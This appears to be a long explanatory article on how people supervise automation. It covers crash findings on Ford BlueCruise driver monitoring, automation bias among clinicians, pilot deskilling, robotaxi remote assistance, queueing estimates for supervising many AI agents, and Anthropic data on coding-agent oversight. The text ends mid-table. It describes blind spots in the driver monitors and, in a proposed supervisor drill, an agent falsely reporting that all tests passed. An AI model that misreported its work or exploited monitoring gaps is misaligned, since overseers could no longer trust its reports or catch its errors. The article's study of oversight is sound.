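The car classified this driver as attentive. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96 per cent of the time looking away without triggering an alert.

The San Antonio driver had also received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. He had therefore looked away for at least 14 of the last 34 seconds. The alerts got him to look back at the road but did not keep his attention there.

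Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, uses a stricter test. To earn its top ratings, a car must warn drivers who look away for three seconds, or whose shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. Even this test might not have caught the San Antonio driver in time, since one two-second look at the road between the alerts would have reset the count.

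### How a phone counted as the road

The Philadelphia driver's gaze appeared perfect in the data, but the camera's picture from two seconds before impact showed her forearms on the wheel and a dark object, probably a phone, in her left hand.

Investigators tested the explanation in a parked Mach-E. They sat a driver in the same position, had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and checked where the system placed his gaze. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded "Front Windshield", regardless of the phone's orientation. When he looked just below the windscreen, it nearly always recorded correctly that his eyes were off the road.

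The camera estimated the direction of his eyes quite well, but it faced him from below the top of the wheel, so it could not see what lay between the wheel and the windscreen. Looking at a phone there meant looking in the same direction as the road. Investigators could not examine the Philadelphia driver's own phone, so the test shows only that she could have used it without an alert.

### Findings, recommendations and Ford's reply

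The NTSB concluded that both drivers relied too much on the automation. It attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and the Philadelphia crash to alcohol and distraction, probably by a phone. Speed also contributed to the Philadelphia crash, as did Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without its speed-limiting feature, though that feature would still have allowed 65 mph in the 45 mph zone.

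The investigators recommended that Ford's driver monitoring add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. They also wanted BlueCruise to work only when emergency braking is on, and to limit speeding more tightly. They asked NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to require better driver monitoring and crash data in all new cars with partial automation, and the Department of Transportation to issue design guidelines.

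Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*. The company promised to consider the recommendations seriously and said that BlueCruise versions 1.4 and later already require emergency braking to be on. The cars that crashed had version 1.0.

Ford also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". That is fair for Philadelphia but misleading for San Antonio, where the Ford driver showed no signs of intoxication. The absence of a defect is also a weak defence, because the monitoring worked as designed and still classified both drivers as attentive.

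The recommendations do not bind Ford or the regulator. NHTSA said it would review them and had three BlueCruise investigations pending, according to CBT News. In September 2026, NHTSA also opened an investigation of openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to their cars, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

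### Do alerts change how people drive?

Many cars check attention through the steering wheel instead of a camera. A sensor measures the slight turning force of the driver's hands, and the car warns the driver if it detects none for a while. In its hands-on mode, BlueCruise waits 15 seconds. This method is cheap, but a person can hold the wheel while reading a message. It can also let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for long periods. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car's driver-assistance system had been active for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

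Drivers adapt to such checks. In *Finding Windows of Opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), volunteers drove cars with partial automation for several weeks and triggered a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. They learned to respond before the alerts escalated, which shows that escalating alerts do change behaviour. But a driver who has learned when to touch the wheel is not necessarily watching the road.

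Other field studies cited by the NTSB found that drivers looked away for longer and used devices more with partial automation than in manual driving. Drivers also did more of both with one carmaker's later system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its earlier one. In a survey of owners of three makes, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent across the makes. The system's design therefore seems to affect attention, although different makes also attract different drivers.

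Some cars go further and lock drivers out of the automation after repeated warnings. This gives drivers who want to keep using it a reason to respond. The field studies don't isolate the effect of lockouts, and a car can only lock drivers out for inattention it detects. Neither BlueCruise driver is recorded as having received anything beyond the early warnings.

### Clinicians who look and still follow

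A clinician can study an image carefully and still accept a wrong answer about it, so a camera would not help with automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
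|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group, which had only five members, got more than half of those cases wrong. A hospital that checks its radiologists only on cases the AI gets right would miss these errors.

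Language models can have the same effect on diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians to receive either sound advice on six written cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The physicians given only sound advice averaged 85 per cent, and the others averaged 73 per cent. Since both groups had sound advice on the other three cases, the loss on the flawed ones was probably larger than 12 points. All the physicians had been trained to use AI and to evaluate its output critically, so training did not fully protect them.

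These experiments included far more errors than a good tool would make, so they can't be used to estimate how many patients automation bias harms. But they show that a person's review is weakest when the machine is wrong, even though the review is meant to catch those errors.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

One possible remedy is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

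So committing to an answer before seeing the AI's makes people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. If committing first leads a doctor to catch three more of those errors but reject good advice in four of the other 90 cases, patients are slightly worse off. In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who gave their opinion first scored 82 per cent, while those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support a general rule of deciding first.

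Explanations are a gentler remedy, but people may take an explanation as another reason to trust the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared simple explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by making them wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked them least. The participants were choosing ingredients for meals, so the result may not hold in busy hospitals.

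Committing first is most useful when missing an error is much worse than rejecting good advice, or when the hospital needs to know how its clinicians perform unaided. It takes time, so it suits a few difficult cases better than every scan.

### Better monitoring, or less reliance on the watcher?

Better monitoring is worthwhile because millions of people already drive cars that depend on their attention. Adding up short glances away from the road may need only new software, though detecting a phone above the steering wheel may need a camera in a different place. Cost is a weak reason not to make these improvements, because the European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

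But monitoring can only show where a person is looking. The radiologists were looking at the mammograms, and the drivers who crashed in Victor's test-track experiments were looking at the obstacle but expected the car to avoid it.

The alternative is to rely less on the driver's attention. A carmaker can limit the automation to speeds at which the car's automatic braking can handle a stationary vehicle. BlueCruise's hands-on mode works up to 113 mph, well beyond what its emergency braking can handle. A new US standard for automatic braking covers situations like the two crashes, so the driver would be a second safeguard instead of the only one. Carmakers can also let drivers share the steering, so they always have something to do. The NTSB reports that this keeps them more engaged, but the car holds its lane less precisely, and shared steering can't work in a hands-free system.

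The NTSB considers designs that keep drivers engaged a stronger approach than warnings, and the evidence on vigilance supports that. Hospitals can similarly use the AI to decide which cases get a second reader, as in the Swedish screening trial, instead of asking one person to catch its errors in every case. For AI agents, the equivalent is to restrict what the agent can do, because the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands did so even though they were looking at the prompts.

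Carmakers are asking more of the drivers who supervise their systems. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that Ford's next BlueCruise will handle motorway junctions, and later city streets, under the driver's supervision, and that several rivals plan similar systems. Drivers have more to watch for on city streets than on a motorway. If the new systems also fail less often, drivers will have even less reason to keep watching.

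## Training people to take over

A person who is watching closely when a machine fails may still not know what to do. Training can teach people the machine's limits, such as that a car's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above a certain speed. It can let them practise taking over, so that they find the right control and look in the right place under pressure. It can also keep up their ability to do the task without the machine.

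People can have some of these and lack others. A driver who has read the manual may know that the car can fail to detect a stopped vehicle but may never have taken over from the car. A programmer who has supervised an agent for a year may know its habits and stop it promptly but be unable to finish the work.

### What pilots keep and what they forget

Long use of automation seems to harm pilots' thinking about a flight more than their handling of the aircraft. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, about three quarters of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a route the crew enters in advance. All had once trained thoroughly in flying without automation. Only two still practised, at least sometimes,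 without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows a pilot where to steer.

They were a little rusty at flying by hand. With both aids off, they strayed from their course on 1 of 48 assignments during the arrival and from their altitude on 5 of 48. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0 and 1. These differences could be due to chance.

Navigating without the computer went much worse. Seven of the 16 pilots misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. Only one avoided every error of this kind. The pilots could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

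Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots lose these skills when they stop following what the computer is doing. During the flights, an experimenter asked roughly every two minutes whether the pilot was thinking about the flight or something else. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). The correlation comes from only 16 pilots, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

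The experiment also tested each pilot only once, so it found weak skills but could not measure whether they had declined. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment that did measure decline. After four months without flying, the pilots in that experiment had kept most of their physical skill, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

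### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed on an Airbus A330 cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

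The crew could have kept the aircraft flying by holding its attitude and thrust steady, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. But according to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the pilots never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Later the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected it and the warning stopped. The pilots had to lower the nose to recover, but when the co-pilot did so, the warning started again, which made lowering the nose seem like a mistake.

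Neither co-pilot had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Other pilots might have struggled too. When Casner and colleagues gave their 16 pilots a similar fault, 15 slowed down until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, while the others had 4 to 13.

All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, so the difficulty was working out what it was and what to do. The simulator was harder than a real flight in one respect, because the second pilot had orders not to offer help. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better than the rest, perhaps because their practice covered only a few familiar faults.

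### Drills that pilots can see coming

Airline pilots have often been told in training which emergency to expect. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes how NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots tested whether this prepares pilots for real emergencies. They gave 18 airline pilots three standard emergencies, including a stall, both in the usual training format and without warning. In the usual format, the pilots responded correctly and much alike. Without warning, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Their training had taught them how to respond but had given them little practice in recognising when to do so.

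Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, isolated the effect of surprise more carefully. Twenty pilots practised recovering from stalls. Each then experienced the same stall twice, once after being told it was coming and once while believing the experiment had moved on to optical and balance illusions. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them, despite having practised it shortly before.

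Less predictable practice may help. In another simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots spent about half an hour handling engine and rudder failures. Half repeated the same failures in blocks and knew what was coming. The others got a changing mix and knew only that something would go wrong. This second group took longer to identify the failures during practice, so an instructor might have judged their training less successful.

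In the final test, pilots flew at a different airport with an engine that lost power and a weakened rudder. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. The groups did equally well on an unrelated surprise, so the varied group had probably learned more about these failures rather than become better at handling surprises in general. The test followed soon after the training, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts.

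Pilots can also learn a first response that suits many emergencies. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a one-hour simulator course that teaches crews to call out a fixed sequence: bring the nose to the horizon, set power to 80 per cent, level the wings, then analyse the problem. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, says surprised pilots can abandon a well-learned procedure for the first thing that comes to mind. The fixed sequence addresses this danger, and such a routine might have prevented the climb on Air France 447.

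Regulators have acted on much of this. Since 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to practise flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall in a simulator. The FAA's 2022 guidance on managing the flight path encourages airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually in training and in normal service. Casner's results suggest that switching off only the autopilot is not enough. A pilot who follows the flight director by hand still relies on the computer for navigation and much of the mental work.

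### What drivers learn from manuals and practice

Car owners get far less training than pilots, often just a manual, though manuals can work in the short term. In a simulator study by Forster and colleagues (2019), *User Education in Automated Driving*, 24 people either read an owner's manual, used an interactive tutorial or received only general information. Both the manual and the tutorial improved people's understanding of the automation and how well they operated it.

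But Beggiato and Krems (2013) found that drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about if they never experienced them. The researchers gave 51 people different descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, and had them drive with it in a simulator three times over six weeks. Forgetting is a serious problem for manuals because the most dangerous failures are usually too rare for a driver to have experienced.

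Drivers who know a car's limits may still fail to act on that knowledge. Some drivers in Victor's test-track experiments crashed despite explicit instructions about what the car could not do.

Practice trains drivers more directly for the takeover. *Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers' Takeover Performance and Automation Trust* (Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems, 2017) compared simulator drivers who had received a description of takeover requests, experienced some, done both, or done neither. Familiarisation helped more in the first takeover than in the second, perhaps because every driver had had some practice by then. It also lowered drivers' trust in the automation. Zhang and colleagues' review likewise found that drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first.

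A short simulator session before someone first uses the system seems worthwhile, mainly because the driver's clumsy first attempt at taking over then happens off the road. A video can show the signal and the correct response, but the driver doesn't practice it. Practice on the road lets the driver feel the real controls, but an instructor can't safely stage the worst failures there. None of these findings shows that one session will still help a driver who first has to take over a year later.

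### Do doctors get worse at finding growths without AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some dates and not others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

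The study compared only procedures without AI, over about three months before and three months after the change:

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas found per patient | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not decline, but these were too rare for a precise comparison.

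When a study compares two periods, other changes can look like an effect of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

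The figures give other reasons for caution. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which would happen if those high rates had been partly luck. The fall was also concentrated among the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell by a statistically insignificant 2.9 points. Even on days with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before the centres started using it. Either the doctors had become less careful on those days too, or something else had changed, such as the mix of patients.

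Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged most of these weaknesses and later described their study as hypothesis-generating. They replied to several letters, including one in which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may redirect their attention when AI takes over part of a task. A doctor who puts less effort into scanning for growths might put more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel. That would be harmless while the AI works, but dangerous if it fails and doctors have not kept up their scanning skills.

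A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
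|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Some of them performed few procedures in the last phase, and they had gained months of experience by then, which could hide a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before (95 per cent interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland, the adjusted odds fell to 0.69 times their earlier level, which is below that interval.

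The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill. The two studies also used different measures of detection, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

A larger Japanese study is consistent with the Norwegian one. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it followed 53 doctors for three years after AI was introduced. In procedures without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the wider medical literature and treats the Polish result as an early signal from a single study, which seems right. Hospitals have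 good reason to measure their doctors' detection rates without AI, but not yet to assume that those rates are falling.

### Programmers who never acquire the skill

A person who learns a task with AI may never acquire the skills that experienced colleagues risk losing. Bainbridge worried about this in process plants, and Anthropic tested it with programmers in a randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, knew Python but not Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half the participants had an AI assistant while they completed two short tasks with Trio, and then everyone took a quiz without AI.

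Participants who had used the AI assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and the others scored 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which was probably good practice. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

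Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who mostly had it write or debug code averaged below 40 per cent. Those who asked it to explain things, or asked only conceptual questions, averaged 65 per cent or more. But participants chose their own approach, and people who ask for explanations may already be more interested in learning.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial did not measure skills months later. It also did not test experts who already know a library. AI can also help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported better quality measures in later colonoscopies for doctors who had trained with AI, though the study included only six doctors and was not randomised. Unlike a coding assistant, which can do the whole exercise, a polyp detector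 marks something the trainee then has to examine.

Weaker skills matter for handovers mainly if they make people miss an agent's errors. The debugging result suggests they do, as does the mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists more often than experienced ones. Neither experiment tested programmers supervising an agent, and finding a fault in a short quiz question is easier than noticing one in a thousand lines of code that an agent has described as finished.

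### Which training to choose

| Training | What it should improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without the machine | The underlying skill | Indirect: unused mental skills fade, but the studies above did not test this remedy |
| Surprise drills | Recognising a failure and choosing a response | Better performance in a small simulator experiment, soon after training |
| Injected faults | Checking the machine's output | More checking in a laboratory experiment |
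| Teaching known failures | Knowledge of the machine's limits | Better understanding, but drivers forget and do not always act on it |

The argument for regular work without the machine is the strongest, because people can't maintain a skill they never use. But when the machine does the job better, working without it makes results worse. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma was 8.1 percentage points higher with AI. If a clinic switched AI off for 100 of every 1,000 patients, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight patients whose adenomas they would have found with AI. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest periods of practice without AI, in routine work or in simulation. Simulation avoids the harm to patients, but it has to be realistic enough for the skill to carry over.

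Working without an agent is less risky for a programmer than flying by hand is for a pilot, since a slow fix rarely hurts anyone. The work should include diagnosis and design, because typing code while an agent decides what to write is like flying by hand with the flight director on.

Injecting faults means deliberately making the machine give wrong answers in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008) with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than the others, but still not thoroughly enough. Injected faults can make people too suspicious, as the bursts of frequent targets did in Wolfe's search experiments, so trainers should count false alarms as well as the faults people catch. Trainers who plant faults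 in live work also need a reliable way to remove every one before it can do harm.

Lessons about known failures are cheap and quick to update, which matters for software that changes every few months, but they cannot cover failures nobody has seen yet. People are more likely to remember the lessons if they also experience the failures in a simulator or a test copy of the system.

A drill for an agent's supervisor could combine several of these methods. The organiser plants a fault, such as a false report that all tests have passed, in a copy of a real project and gives the project to the supervisor as ordinary work. The supervisor has to notice the problem, stop the agent and finish the task by hand. The organiser should change the fault each time and include some projects with no fault. Otherwise, the supervisor will learn only how to pass the drill, as airline pilots did with theirs.

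## Supervising AI agents that run for hours and in large numbers

Even a well-trained supervisor has limited attention, and many people now divide theirs among several agents. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually has three or four coding sessions running at once and checks on them when he needs to. One night he started an agent at 10 pm, and it worked until 5 am and produced three proposed code changes. His account comes from Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, so it shows that this way of working is possible but not how common it is.

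### How long coding agents work alone

Most runs are much shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

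The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition explain part of it. Since then, Vorwerck reports, a classifier has replaced most approval prompts, and Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The agent took about 10 actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, shares estimated by using a model to analyse the transcripts.

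### Better oversight, or less of it?

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. New users interrupted about 5 per cent of turns (the agent's runs of work between stops), while experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent.

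Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, writing that experienced users "grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often".

The interruption rate can't settle this because nobody counted the errors that users missed. Users who approve every action can object by refusing one, so part of the increase may be the same objections in another form. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with mistakes. In 32 per cent of cases, users supplied missing context or corrections. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step alone. At 10 actions per turn, a 9 per cent rate means roughly one interruption for every 110 actions.

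Experienced users are checking fewer individual actions. They may not have lost much protection, because the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment refused so few of the dangerous commands. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users may therefore be supervising less partly because less supervision is needed.

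Knowing the subject seems to help people rescue a troubled session. Anthropic found that experts still reached a verified success in 15 per cent of such sessions, and novices in 4 per cent. Novices gave up without any code written in 19 per cent of them, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. But a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so it may have rated users as more expert because their sessions went well.

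Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. These questions are useful, but a supervisor who relies on them will not learn of failures the agent doesn't flag.

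### One person, many robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have already had to work out how a few people can help many machines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for about 43 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 by November, so the ratio has probably changed.

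The assistants answer requests that unsure cars send to a shared pool, rather than watching particular cars. An assistant might check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving and can reject the advice. Waymo wrote in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. A more senior team deals with collisions and the police.

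Other companies sent similar letters. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, said a lorry should stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

A staffing ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often the cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo's other figures do limit how much help its staff could give. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars gave about 400,000 rides a week, so even if the assistants were never idle, they could spend an average of less than two minutes on each ride. That is too little for routine remote driving but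 could be enough for frequent advice.

Chinese regulators used to require about one remote worker for every three cars, but the robotaxi company Pony.ai has one for every 20 and aims for one for every 30, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

An answer can also be wrong. Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car was supposed to be able to reject unsafe advice, but it followed the assistant's.

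### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. They drove through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

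The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars coped well. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5.55 pm the company suspended its service and worked faster to park the cars or return them to their depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

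The remaining stops still did harm. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a city hearing in March 2026, says people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires. In one case, city staff waited almost an hour for Waymo to respond. The account also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure probably counts stops rather than individual cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

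Each request was a sensible precaution on its own. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule when it ran far fewer cars, and the rule had worked in smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

Answering the requests one at a time may also have been the wrong approach. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. The same event can therefore increase the need for help and weaken the connection staff use to provide it.

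Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo can also mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes let staff handle a power cut as one event instead of answering hundreds of separate requests.

A hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025 caused a similar rush of work, but Pony.ai's cars pulled over without help from remote staff, according to KrASIA's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. A remote assistant then spent several hours checking the cars and phoning passengers, which she described as "tense and incredibly busy".

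### How many agents can one person answer?

Suppose that, on average, each AI agent asks for help once every two hours and a person takes four minutes to answer. One person can then give 15 answers an hour, which is enough for 30 agents if the requests are perfectly spaced. In practice, some requests come close together, so some agents have to wait.

The simplest queueing model assumes that requests arrive independently at random, and that most answers are short but a few are long. If λ requests arrive per hour and the person can answer μ per hour, the average wait in hours before an answer begins is

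wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

With 20 agents, λ is 10 and μ is 15, so the wait is 10/75 of an hour, or 8 minutes.

| Agents | Answering work that arrives each hour | Average wait if agents keep working after they ask | Average wait if agents stop until they get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 minutes | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 28 | 56 minutes | 56 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 40 | 80 minutes | Grows without limit | 38 minutes |

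The third column uses the formula. Going from 20 agents to 28 makes the wait seven times as long, because the person's spare time for catching up after a busy spell falls from 20 minutes an hour to 4. With 40 agents, the person never catches up.

The last column uses a variant of the model in which a waiting agent can't ask anything else. This keeps the queue from growing forever, but only because agents sit idle. With 40 agents, about ten are waiting at any moment, and the person almost always has a request to answer.

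Both versions assume that the agents ask independently. If 20 agents share a test server and it crashes, they may all ask at once. A person who answers them one by one needs 80 minutes. The average agent waits 38 minutes and the last one waits 76. If unrelated requests keep arriving at the usual rate, the backlog shrinks by only 20 minutes of work each hour, so clearing it takes about four hours.

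If the system groups the 20 requests and shows that they have the same cause, one four-minute answer may be enough. But two agents may report the same error for different reasons, so the person should be able to open the individual requests.

Sharing the work between people helps with ordinary busy spells. If two people each supervise 20 agents, an agent waits 8 minutes for an answer, but if they share one queue of 40 agents, the wait drops to about 3 minutes. However, each person then gets questions about work they have not followed. If this raises the average time to answer from four minutes to five, the wait becomes about 11 minutes, longer than with separate queues. Remote assistants can share a queue because a car's question is usually about the scene in front of it. An agent's question may depend on hours of earlier decisions, so sharing the queue works only with good briefings.

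An organisation can also limit the number of agents. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available when they are overloaded. A software team could hold back new agents when those already running wait too long for a supervisor's answer. This leaves computing capacity unused, but so does leaving agents waiting, and a supervisor in a hurry is more likely to approve something without reading it.

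### Handing AI research to agents

AI companies have the largest groups of agents to supervise, because they use them to develop new AI. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The report examines how far companies have handed over the execution, review and decisions in this research to AI, and relies mostly on what the companies had published about themselves.

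| Function | What the company reported | Company |
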